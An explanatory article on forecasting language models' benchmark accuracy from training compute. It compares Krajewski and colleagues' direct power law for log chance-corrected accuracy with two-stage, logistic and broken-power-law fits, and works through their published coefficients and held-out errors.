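# Forecasting language-model benchmark accuracy from training compute: direct power laws and two-stage methods

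## What is being forecast, and from what

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. They then test the trained model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers in subjects such as science, arithmetic and programming. This means they learn the model's score only after paying for the training.

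A developer who has trained a few dozen small models and plans one much larger run wants to predict the large model's benchmark score. A good forecast would help the developer decide whether the run is worth its price, or which of two training recipes to use for it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments such as these, rather than the final training run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model. The forecasts discussed here mostly concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, before a developer tunes the model to follow instructions.

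### Training compute, parameters and tokens

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. It depends almost entirely on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits the text into.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual count. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. That is the forward pass, and it yields the prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, so four more. Six operations per parameter per token gives

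C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) is the central study on this subject. Its largest model has 17.58 billion parameters, and the team, at Apple, trained it on 357.4 billion tokens. The training compute, estimated as six times the product of those numbers, is 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs, which would take a machine doing a quadrillion operations per second about 436 days.

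The formula is approximate. It leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, which *ScAn-Bench* (2026) includes as a separate term. Its result also depends on which parameters are counted, and this choice matters more for small models. The Apple models share a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Based on their listed dimensions, one vocabulary table accounts for about 5% of the parameters in the largest model and about 96% in the smallest, which has 0.04 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues still got a reasonable scaling law from each of the six ways of counting they tried on small models.

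Dividing D by N gives the token-to-parameter ratio, which is about 20 for the large Apple run. This number comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find how best to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. A model with 1 billion parameters should get about 20.2 billion tokens, which takes 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. To test this at scale, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, a ratio of about 1, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

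Compute alone does not determine a model's score. The Apple list includes a model with 7.71 billion parameters trained on 150.7 billion tokens, and another with 3.96 billion parameters trained on 301.4 billion tokens. Their compute differs by less than 3%, but their ratios of tokens to parameters are about 20 and 76. A formula whose only input is C must give both nearly the same forecast, so it is suitable only when the ratio is held fixed across runs. Otherwise, N and D have to be separate inputs. Many developers deliberately go far past a ratio of 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of roughly 1,875 for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Training a small model this way takes more compute than necessary to reach a given loss, but the model then takes less compute to run.

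### Loss and its scaling law

Training reduces the next-token loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss there is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better.

Hoffmann and colleagues described how the loss depends on model size and data with a formula that has since become standard:

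L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss per token, which even an ideal predictor would have because people do not write perfectly predictable text. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to actual training runs.

Their published constants are a poor choice for a worked example, because *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and found that the published fit did not describe it adequately. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) gives a newer set, from 60 runs on the FineWeb web dataset: E = 1.8383, A = 216.58, α = 0.2999, B = 4,964.42 and β = 0.4274. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.84, 0.43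 and 0.20, for a loss of 2.47. Increasing both N and D tenfold takes a hundred times the compute and changes the terms to 1.84, 0.22 and 0.07, for a loss of 2.13. The reducible part falls by more than half, but the total falls by only about 14%.

E depends on the text as well as on the fit. It drops to 1.6857 on FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version of the same data. Losses measured on different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

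The formula has two inputs, but it collapses to one if the developer always splits the budget in the best way. At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to tokens changes nothing, and this happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The two terms then shrink in step. Substituting C = 6ND leaves

L(C) = E + k/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

where k is another constant. With the FineWeb values γ is about 0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute leaves roughly two thirds of the reducible loss in place.

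Loss became the usual thing to forecast because curves like this one work well. Kaplan and colleagues found smooth power laws, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described fitting a power law plus an irreducible term to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of code. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. It chose loss because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures.

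Benchmark accuracy is noisier than loss partly because it averages over fewer items. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points from the choice of questions alone, while a loss can average over millions of tokens. Accuracy also scores each question as entirely right or wrong. If the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 24% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, the loss on the right answer falls a lot but the score does not change.

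Customers care about which tasks a model can do. A developer who sees the loss fall from 2.47 to 2.13 still cannot tell whether the model can do school arithmetic.

### Scoring a benchmark

Benchmark accuracy, Q, is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Benchmarks differ in what counts as answering, and the twelve in the Apple study cover the common cases.

Evaluators usually score multiple-choice questions without having the model write an answer. They compute the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most likely one as the model's choice. One variant first adjusts for answer length, because a long answer contains more tokens and so tends to have a lower total probability. Krajewski and colleagues use the length-adjusted score for five benchmarks, including ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing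 a sensible continuation of an everyday scene). For GPT-4, OpenAI instead presented all the options together and asked for the letter of the right one. The same model can therefore get different accuracies on the same benchmark, and a forecast fitted under one procedure applies only to that procedure.

Other benchmarks require the model to generate an answer. The trivia questions of TriviaQA and the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K are scored by exact match, in which the evaluator compares the model's answer with the reference answer. For code, the evaluator runs the model's program against a set of tests. The pass rate with one attempt per problem is called pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − q)^k if each attempt on a problem succeeds independently with probability q. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would solve the problem about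 65% of the time in ten tries, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

A model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. This is the chance level: 25% on MMLU, with its four options, and 50% on Winogrande, which has two. For generated answers and code it is effectively zero. Real models do not guess evenly, though, and Krajewski and colleagues estimated the chance level for their length-adjusted benchmarks by training ten tiny models and averaging the scores. They got 29.1% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on its harder sibling, ARC-Challenge. To put benchmarks on a common footing they then rescaled accuracy:

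Q' = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

Here Q_random is the chance level, and Q' is the chance-corrected accuracy, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 80% on ARC-Easy becomes about 0.72, and 75% on Winogrande becomes 0.5.

Accuracy is thus bounded between chance and 1, and the real ceiling may be a little lower because some benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. Loss has no upper limit, since each halving of the probability of the right token adds another 0.69. As loss falls, it levels off at E, a value that is unknown until the curve is fitted. A formula for forecasting accuracy has to stay between chance and 1. One that adds ten points for every tenfold increase in compute will eventually predict a score above 100%.

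### Fitting, extrapolating and measuring the error

Fitting a curve means choosing its constants so that it passes as close as possible to the results of existing training runs. Extrapolating means using the curve to predict the result at a larger compute budget than any of those runs used. A developer planning one large run cares only about whether the extrapolation is accurate, and a close fit is weak evidence that it will be.

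In an invented example, a developer's models score 40%, 50% and 60% at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fits these scores exactly, and a curve that bends towards 100% can pass within half a point of each. At 10²² FLOPs the line gives 70% and the curve 68%, a gap that noise could easily hide. At 10²⁴ FLOPs they give 90% and 81%, and the developer could not have told from the original three scores which forecast to believe.

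*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) first examines how well a function of compute can fit pass rates, and then how well it can predict them.

The standard test is to leave some runs, usually the largest, out of the fit and compare the forecast with their actual scores. In their main test, Krajewski and colleagues fitted runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and held out larger ones, up to a little over six times that limit. Lourie and colleagues, who forecast loss, use models of 4 to 34 million parameters for the fit, 67 to 134 million for validation and 268 million for the final test. The validation group lets researchers compare methods without using the final test models. A stricter test is to register the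 forecast before training finishes, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were close. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Two averages summarise the forecast errors. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between forecast and observed score. The mean relative error (MRE) divides each distance by the observed score before averaging. Suppose a developer forecasts 72% for a model that scores 70%, and 19% for one that scores 20%. The distances are 2 points and 1 point, so the MAE is 0.015, or 1.5 points. The relative errors are 2.9% and 5%, so the MRE is 3.9%.

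MAE and MRE can rank the same forecasts differently. With their direct formula, Krajewski and colleagues report a slightly lower MAE on WebQS, a set of factual questions with generated answers, than on ARC-Easy (0.0166 against 0.0186). But the MRE is higher on WebQS (7.28% against 2.37%), because the held-out models score around 23% on WebQS and around 78% on ARC-Easy. MRE can also make a forecast look better than it is when scores are high. On SciQ, another science benchmark, the MRE is only 0.55%, but the models score about 93%, and the same error would be about 7% relative to the 7% of questions they get wrong.

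The direct method fits benchmark accuracy to training compute in one step. The two-stage method, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as the traditional approach, first fits a loss to compute and then accuracy to that loss.

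## The direct law: log accuracy as a power law in compute

The direct formula of Krajewski and colleagues has two positive constants, A and α, which they fit separately for each benchmark:

−ln Q' = A / C^α

C is training compute, ln is the natural logarithm and Q' is the chance-corrected accuracy. The left-hand side is 0 for a perfect score and grows without limit as the score falls towards chance, so it behaves much like a loss. The right-hand side is a power law, like the reducible part of the next-token loss. It has no counterpart to the irreducible term E because the basic law assumes that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* fits the same form to GSM8K with an added constant, which allows for a ceiling below a perfect score.

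Solving for the score gives

Q' = exp(−A / C^α)

Q = Q_random + (1 − Q_random) × Q'

Without the chance correction, the law would fail on multiple-choice benchmarks. Small models that guess among four options all score about 25%, so −ln Q levels off near 1.39 as compute falls, while a power law and the corrected quantity −ln Q' both keep rising. If a model answered a share Q' of the questions correctly and guessed on the rest, it would score Q on average.

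An error in Q_random matters most for weak models. On ARC-Easy, an observed accuracy of 35% gives a Q' of 0.08 if Q_random is the measured chance level of about 29%, but 0.13 if it is the 25% expected from four options. At an accuracy of 80%, the choice of Q_random makes little difference.

Taking logarithms once more turns the law into a straight line:

ln(−ln Q') = ln A − α × ln C

Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because the results of their early experiments fell roughly along such lines. They do not derive it from a theory of how models learn. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, finds both constants directly, without the trial-and-error search that more complicated curves need.

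The double logarithm magnifies noise at both ends of the scale. An error of 0.01 in Q' moves the left-hand side by about 0.03 when Q' is 0.37, but by 0.07 when Q' is 0.05 and by 0.21 when Q' is 0.95. Scores at or below chance cannot be included in the fit, because Q' is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. The team therefore used only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance. This filter does not reduce noise at the top of the scale, which is a concern on an easy benchmark like SciQ, where the largest models reach a Q' of about 0.9.

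### Plain power laws and broken ones

A simpler option is to apply the power law to accuracy itself, Q = a − b/C^c, so that accuracy climbs towards a limit a. Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the one before. Krajewski and colleagues rejected it because, in their ARC-Easy and HellaSwag results, the gains grow at small budgets and shrink only at larger ones.

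*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves that the second derivative of a plain power law is never zero at a positive budget. The curve therefore has no inflection point, where it would switch from bending upwards to bending downwards, but inflection points are common in practice. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes curves that start flat, close to the initial performance, and only gradually turn into a power law.

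This objection holds only when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, where the direct law has an inflection point in the middle of its range and the plain power law has none. On an ordinary axis, the direct law is also concave almost everywhere. It bends upwards only while −ln Q' is greater than (1 + α)/α. With an α of 0.18, that means a Q' below about 0.0014, which is too small to distinguish from guessing.

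A plain power law can still work well when every run lies on the flattening part of the curve. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) fits one to average benchmark accuracy during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining. Its curve for ordinary training rises only from 66.52% to 66.92% as compute increases sixfold, with no early upward bend that a power law would miss.

Caballero and colleagues' own proposal is the broken neural scaling law (BNSL), a form they took over from astrophysics. It joins several power laws with smooth bends. The version with one join is

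Q = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

and it has six constants. When C is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the distance between Q and a changes as C^(−c₀). When C is far above d, the bracket behaves like a second power law and the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). The constant d therefore marks the budget at which one power law gives way to the other, and f sets how gradual the change is. For a rising accuracy, b is usually negative and a is the limit that the score approaches. Every further join multiplies the expression by another bracket and adds three more constants.

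With enough joins, a BNSL can follow any smooth curve of one variable, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so a close fit is not evidence for it. They argue for it from its extrapolations, which were the most accurate on 75% of the language tasks they tried, while none of the four simpler forms was best on more than 10%. Those four did not include a power law for −ln Q', so the comparison does not directly test the Apple formula.

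Krajewski and colleagues fitted a one-join BNSL, which has six constants, to their own runs and got strange values. On all twelve benchmarks the break d lies beyond their largest budget of 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs, mostly by a factor of seven or more. The bends are very gradual, so the runs show the curve starting to turn, but none reaches the second power law. The limit a is 85% on ARC-Easy but 152% on GSM8K, which is impossible for an accuracy. The direct law cannot produce a score above 100%, whatever its constants. On larger held-out models the two formulas had similar errors, with the direct law's slightly lower on average.

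### A curve that is steepest at 0.37

To see the shape of the direct law, write x for ln C. The law becomes

Q' = exp(−A × e^(−αx))

which mathematicians call a Gompertz curve. It is an S-shaped curve like the better-known logistic, but a lopsided one.

The steepest point follows from a short calculation. Let u stand for −ln Q', so that Q' = e^(−u). As x increases, u shrinks at the rate αu, and Q' therefore rises at the rate

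dQ'/dx = α × u × e^(−u)

The product u × e^(−u) is largest when u is 1, so the curve is steepest at Q' = 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the values of the two constants. Its slope there is α/e. The steepest point corresponds to an accuracy of 37% on a benchmark with generated answers, 53% on a four-option test with a chance level of 25%, and 68% on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%.

The constants decide where along the compute axis the steep part falls and how far it stretches. Setting u to 1 gives the budget at the steepest point, C* = A^(1/α), and the law then takes a form that is easier to interpret:

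−ln Q' = (C*/C)^α

C* is an amount of compute, so a developer can compare it with a budget, whereas A is hard to interpret on its own. A benchmark with a larger C* needs more compute before scores climb, and one with a larger α climbs more abruptly. Under the two-parameter law of Krajewski and colleagues, benchmark curves differ only in where the climb happens and how abrupt it is.

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q' by the same factor, 10^(−α), but the resulting gain in accuracy varies. It is small near chance, largest when Q' is around 0.37, and small again near the maximum.

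Close to a perfect score the law turns into something more familiar. When Q' is near 1, −ln Q' is almost equal to 1 − Q', so

1 − Q' ≈ A / C^α

This is an ordinary power law for the error rate. The approximation is good when Q' is 0.9, where −log Q' is 0.105 and 1 − Q' is 0.100, but poor when Q' is 0.5, where the values are 0.69 and 0.50. The raw error rate, 1 − Q, follows the same power law with a smaller constant, because it equals (1 − Q_random) × (1 − Q').

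A logistic curve in log compute is the obvious alternative:

Q' = 1 / (1 + (C₀/C)^k)

The logistic curve is steepest at 0.5 and symmetric about that point. Its error rate also becomes a power law near the top, so the two curves differ mainly at the bottom, where the logistic score falls in proportion to C^k and the Gompertz score falls faster than any power of compute. On a logistic curve, rising from 0.1 to 0.5 takes as many factors of ten of compute as rising from 0.5 to 0.9. On a Gompertz curve, rising from 0.37 to 0.9 takes 2.7 times as many as rising from 0.1 to 0.37. If the Gompertz form is right, a developer should expect accuracy to rise quickly once progress becomes visible, then slow down as it approaches 1.

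*Universal scaling law* (2026) favors a logistic form. It uses the logarithm of (Q − a)/(1 − Q), where a is the accuracy floor. If a is the chance level, this equals the logarithm of Q'/(1 − Q'), which rises linearly with log compute when Q' follows a logistic curve. On HellaSwag, the paper compares a power law for this quantity with a logistic accuracy curve with a fitted ceiling, and finds the two similar.

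### Reading the published coefficients

Krajewski and colleagues publish A and α for all twelve benchmarks, but as labelled, these values predict practically perfect accuracy on every benchmark at any compute budget a developer might use. For ARC-Easy, they list A as 0.8320 and α as 8.4951, which makes −ln Q' about 10^(−170) at 10²⁰ FLOPs. Swapping the two values also gives practically perfect accuracy.

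The table makes sense if the column headed A contains e^(−α) and the column headed α contains ln A. This is an inference, but such a mix-up could easily happen. The straight-line fit returns a slope, −α, and an intercept, ln A, so A is the exponential of the intercept. A script that received the two numbers in the wrong order would take the exponential of the slope instead, leave the intercept unchanged, and print these columns.

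On this reading, α for ARC-Easy is −ln 0.8320, or about 0.184, and A is e^8.4951, or about 4,890. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, C^α is about 4,770, so −ln Q' = A/C^α ≈ 1.03 and Q' ≈ 0.36. The chance level in the same table is 0.2918, so the forecast accuracy is 0.2918 + 0.7082 × 0.36, or about 0.55. The same steps give the other entries below, including those for HellaSwag (α = 0.287) and GSM8K (α = 0.373).

| Training compute (FLOPs) | ARC-Easy, −ln Q' | ARC-Easy, Q' | ARC-Easy accuracy | HellaSwag accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
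|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.03 | 0.36 | 55% | 48% | 1% |
| 10²¹ | 0.67 | 0.51 | 65% | 66% | 16% |
| 10²² | 0.44 | 0.64 | 75% | 80% | 46% |
| 10²³ | 0.29 | 0.75 | 82% | 89% | 72% |

These scores are plausible, and a second formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted gives similar ones. It takes parameters and tokens as separate inputs, −ln Q' = A/N^α + B/D^β, and its published coefficients work as labelled. At 20 tokens per parameter, it gives ARC-Easy accuracies within half a point of those in the table at all four budgets. The two formulas agree to within 1 point on HellaSwag and 1.5 points on GSM8K. They were fitted to overlapping sets of runs, so their agreement supports this reading of the table but doesn't test whether the law itself is right.

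For ARC-Easy, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q' by 0.655. Accuracy rises fastest at about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, where it is 55% and gains about 11 points per tenfold increase. The gains then shrink, with steps of roughly 11, 9 and 7 points in the table. A model would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to reach a Q' of 0.9 (93% accuracy). That is more than 600 times the largest budget in the Apple study, so the figure illustrates how slowly accuracy rises at high compute and is not a reliable forecast.

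GSM8K's curve is the most abrupt of the twelve. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q' by 0.42, and the curve is steepest at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the formula gives an accuracy of about 0.004%, so a developer testing models trained with that much compute would see no correct answers. At 10²¹ FLOPs, it gives 16%.

ARC-Easy also shows how much the choice of curve matters. A logistic curve drawn through the direct law's values at 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOPs differs from it by less than 1 point at 10²¹. At 10²³, the logistic gives 83.4% and the direct law 82.3%. At 10²⁴, they give 89.7% and 87.8%, while the fitted BNSL, which is nearing its limit, gives only 84.9%. The gap between the logistic and the direct law grows faster below 10²⁰ FLOPs than above 10²², and at 10¹⁸ the logistic gives 39.6% and the direct law 35.7%. Small models take little compute to train, so a developer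 could distinguish these two curves more easily with small models than with large ones if accuracy close to chance were less noisy.

### The earlier GPT-4 forecast

A power law for the logarithm of a success rate was not new in 2025. OpenAI used one in 2023 to forecast how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, the set of Python programming problems. With the letters used above, its formula is

−(mean of ln q) = A / C^α

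where q is the model's pass rate on a single problem and the mean runs over a group of problems. For code the formula needs no chance correction. The models behind the fit had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That is a far longer extrapolation than in the Apple team's main test, and most of the forecasts were still close.

OpenAI's formula resembles the direct law, but it takes the logarithm of each problem's pass rate and then averages the results. Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of benchmark accuracy, which is already an average over questions.

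A two-question example shows the difference between the negative logarithm of mean accuracy and OpenAI's measure, which averages the negative logarithms of the separate pass rates. If a model solves each question half the time, both measures are 0.69. If it solves one question 90% of the time and the other 10%, mean accuracy is still 50% and its negative logarithm is still 0.69, but the separate values are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. OpenAI's measure gives much more weight to the hard question. A developer cannot work out the score from a forecast of 1.20, because many pairs of pass rates give that value with different mean accuracies.

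A pass rate of zero would make OpenAI's average infinite. Very low rates are also hard to measure, because estimating a rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of attempts. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It also noted that performance on individual problems may occasionally worsen with scale, even though the average follows the curve.

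The two laws cannot both hold exactly on a benchmark with questions of mixed difficulty. Suppose two questions, with pass rates of 90% and 10%, each follow OpenAI's law with the same exponent, and extra compute halves the negative logarithm of each rate. The rates become 95% and 32%, so mean accuracy rises from 50% to 63%. Halving the negative logarithm of mean accuracy instead would predict 71%. The two methods nearly agree when the questions are about equally hard; with pass rates of 50% and 40%, both give about 67%. OpenAI's grouping of questions by difficulty therefore made the average log pass rate track the actual pass rate more closely than it would have across all of HumanEval.

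## The 130 training runs behind the direct law

Krajewski and colleagues tested the direct law on many models that differed in size and length of training but in little else. They count 130 experiments over 48 compute budgets, but their published list has about 150 entries, so the count must leave some out. The budgets range from just under 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 3.77 × 10²², a factor of about 42,000. The runs fall into five groups, with about 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 training tokens per parameter. The largest group, at 20 tokens per parameter, has 56 runs. The basic law uses only this group because compute is the law's only input.

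### One recipe at every size

All the models are decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models. A model with L layers has L attention heads and a width of 128 × L. The smallest has 2 layers and a width of 256, and the largest has 44 layers and a width of 5,632.

The batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update, is 64 for a run of 1.8 billion tokens and grows with the square root of a run's total token count, reaching about 900 for the largest run. The team tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, on a small model and used μ-parametrization to carry it over to the others. This method rescales a network's internals so that the best learning rate stays roughly the same as the network gets wider.

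Without these rules, the small models might be badly tuned and the large ones well tuned. Accuracy would then climb faster with compute than it should, and the fitted curve would be too steep. Because the runs share one recipe, the results may not carry over to others. Krajewski and colleagues warn that the exponents could depend on the recipe, and they did not test other optimizers or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

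The training text mixes DCLM, a large filtered collection of web pages, with code and mathematics. The twelve benchmarks cover similar subjects. Six are multiple choice: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, HellaSwag, Winogrande and PIQA, which tests knowledge of everyday physical tasks. WebQS, TriviaQA and GSM8K require a generated answer, and LAMBADA requires the last word of a passage. The other two, HumanEval and the harder LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), test programming.

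### Ten held-out runs

The main test splits the runs at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 46 runs fall below that limit and are available for the fit. Ten lie above it:

| Parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7.71 | 6.98 × 10²¹ | 1.2 |
| 8.41 | 8.37 × 10²¹ | 1.4 |
| about 9.1 | 9.97 × 10²¹ | 1.7 |
| about 9.9 | 1.19 × 10²² | 2.0 |
| 13.40 | 2.15 × 10²² | 3.6 |
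| 14.33 | 2.54 × 10²² | 4.2 |
| 16.51 | 3.22 × 10²² | 5.4 |
| 17.58 (three runs) | 3.77 × 10²² | 6.3 |

Four of the ten runs are within a factor of two of the limit, where even a mediocre curve should do well. Three others use the largest model at a single budget. These repeats help average out random variation between runs, but they test the curve at only one point. The held-out runs therefore cover eight budgets, only four of which are more than twice the limit.

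The largest run used 6.5 times as much compute as the largest run available for the fit. Krajewski and colleagues published the study in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with an abstract that gives this ratio as up to 6.7. That abstract has the same model size and number of tokens as the one on Apple's website, but it doesn't mention the comparison with two-stage forecasts. It may be an earlier draft.

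The law predicts scores at up to 6.5 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it. On a logarithmic scale, this extrapolation is short compared with the range of the 46 smaller runs, which span a factor of about 5,800 in compute. Some benchmarks use fewer runs, because the team dropped those scoring less than 5 percentage points above chance. On ARC-Easy, the fitted curve is above that threshold even at the smallest budget, so nearly all 46 runs should remain. On GSM8K, the curve reaches the threshold only at about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That leaves about 16 runs spanning a factor of 17, so the extrapolation is longer relative to the range of the fit.

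### Errors by benchmark

Averaged over the twelve benchmarks, the held-out MAE is 0.0203 (about 2 percentage points) for the direct law and 0.0254 for the BNSL, the flexible curve with six constants. Each formula is more accurate on six benchmarks, but the BNSL has the higher average error because the gaps are larger on the six where it is less accurate.

The two fits also use different data and methods. For the BNSL, Krajewski and colleagues kept every run that scored above chance, because weak models help locate the bottom of the curve. They searched for the BNSL's constants with basin-hopping, which repeatedly jumps to a new starting point and looks for the best fit nearby. The result may depend on the search settings, whereas a developer can repeat the direct law's least-squares fit exactly.

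Results for individual benchmarks vary widely around the averages. The table lists five benchmarks in order of relative error. Its last column shows how much the fitted direct law rises, on average, between the limit of 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and the ten held-out budgets. This rise is roughly the error from assuming that scores stop improving at the limit.

| Benchmark | Held-out MRE | Held-out MAE (points) | Average rise of the curve (points) |
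|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.55% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.37% | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| WebQS | 7.28% | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K | 9.7% | about 5 | 15 |
| LBPP | 13.4% | about 1.5 | 3.6 |

The MAEs for GSM8K and LBPP are estimates, calculated by multiplying the relative error by the typical score of the held-out models. The last column uses constants fitted to all the runs, so it describes the observed results rather than forecasting them.

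LBPP has the worst relative error but one of the better absolute errors, because the held-out models solve only about 11% of its problems. GSM8K is the benchmark where a developer would notice the error. Its curve is the steepest of the twelve, so there was much more improvement to predict. The five benchmarks differ less when measured against the last column than they do in MRE. On each, the law's error is between about 30% and 45% of the error from assuming no further improvement.

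Krajewski and colleagues also varied the cut-off, starting from 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and counted a forecast as a success if its MRE stayed below 10%. The direct law performed best, followed closely by the BNSL, so the result at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs was not just due to a lucky choice of cut-off. The team reports average errors but no prediction intervals, which would give a range likely to contain the next model's score. Someone forecasting a single run's GSM8K score would know that past forecasts missed by about 5 points on average, but not how often to expect a miss of 10 points.

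### Separate terms for parameters and tokens

To use the runs at all five ratios, the team replaced compute with its two ingredients:

−ln Q' = A/N^α + B/D^β

The right-hand side has the form of Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula without the irreducible term. It has four constants per benchmark, and the average held-out mean absolute error is 0.018.

The formula can separate models that the basic law treats as the same, such as the two with almost equal compute but ratios of about 20 and 76. With the published constants for ARC-Easy, the calculation is:

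| | 7.71 billion parameters | 3.96 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter term, A/N^α | 0.301 | 0.387 |
| Token term, B/D^β | 0.160 | 0.123 |
| −ln Q' | 0.462 | 0.510 |
| Q' | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 73.8% | 71.7% |

The extra text improves the smaller model's accuracy, but not enough to make up for its size. The larger model leads by 2 points here, by about 1 point on HellaSwag, and by 4 points on GSM8K (40% against 36%). A developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run can use the formula to estimate how much accuracy they would lose.

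The same constants imply a best way to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens, under the same condition as for loss. At about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the implied best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter for GSM8K, about 24 for HellaSwag and about 4 for ARC-Easy. The ARC-Easy ratio is well outside the range that the team trained, and moving from a ratio of 20 to 4 would raise the ARC-Easy forecast by only about 1 point. When the forecast changes this little with the ratio, a small error in the constants can shift the optimum a long way. The ARC-Easy ratio is therefore not worth acting on.

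There is little held-out evidence for ratios other than 20 tokens per parameter. Only three runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs used another ratio, one each at about 10, 40 and 80. The largest of them used 1.00 × 10²² FLOPs. The largest run at a ratio of 160 used only 3.01 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with 1.73 billion parameters and 290.4 billion tokens. If the team kept the same cut-off for this test, most of the average error of 0.018 comes from the ten runs at a ratio of 20. The formula fits the runs at other ratios, but its forecasts for large models at those ratios have barely been tested. Llama 3 8B has a ratio of roughly 1,875, far higher than any of these runs.

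### A ceiling below a perfect score

Faulty questions can keep even the best model below 100%, and Krajewski and colleagues allowed for them by adding a constant:

−ln Q' = A / C^α + E

As compute grows, the first term approaches zero and the score approaches a ceiling of e^(−E). If E is 0, the formula reduces to the basic law.

The fitted ceiling was 1 on seven of the twelve benchmarks, so the extra constant had no effect there. The team considers the values for three others meaningful: 0.903 on PIQA, 0.912 on HellaSwag and 0.947 on LAMBADA. If these are limits on the chance-corrected score, as in the formula above, the first two correspond to ordinary accuracies of about 95% and 93%. The LAMBADA value needs no conversion because the chance level is zero.

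The constant starts to matter when a forecast gets close to the fitted limit. On HellaSwag, the basic law's forecast passes that limit a little before 10²⁴ FLOPs and keeps improving, while the forecast from the formula with the constant never passes it.

The ceilings of 0.776 on Winogrande and 0.51 on WebQS are probably wrong, as the team acknowledges, because the models in the fit scored too far below them to show where the curve would level off. The WebQS forecast still improved with its implausible ceiling, and the held-out MAE fell from 0.0166 to 0.0028.

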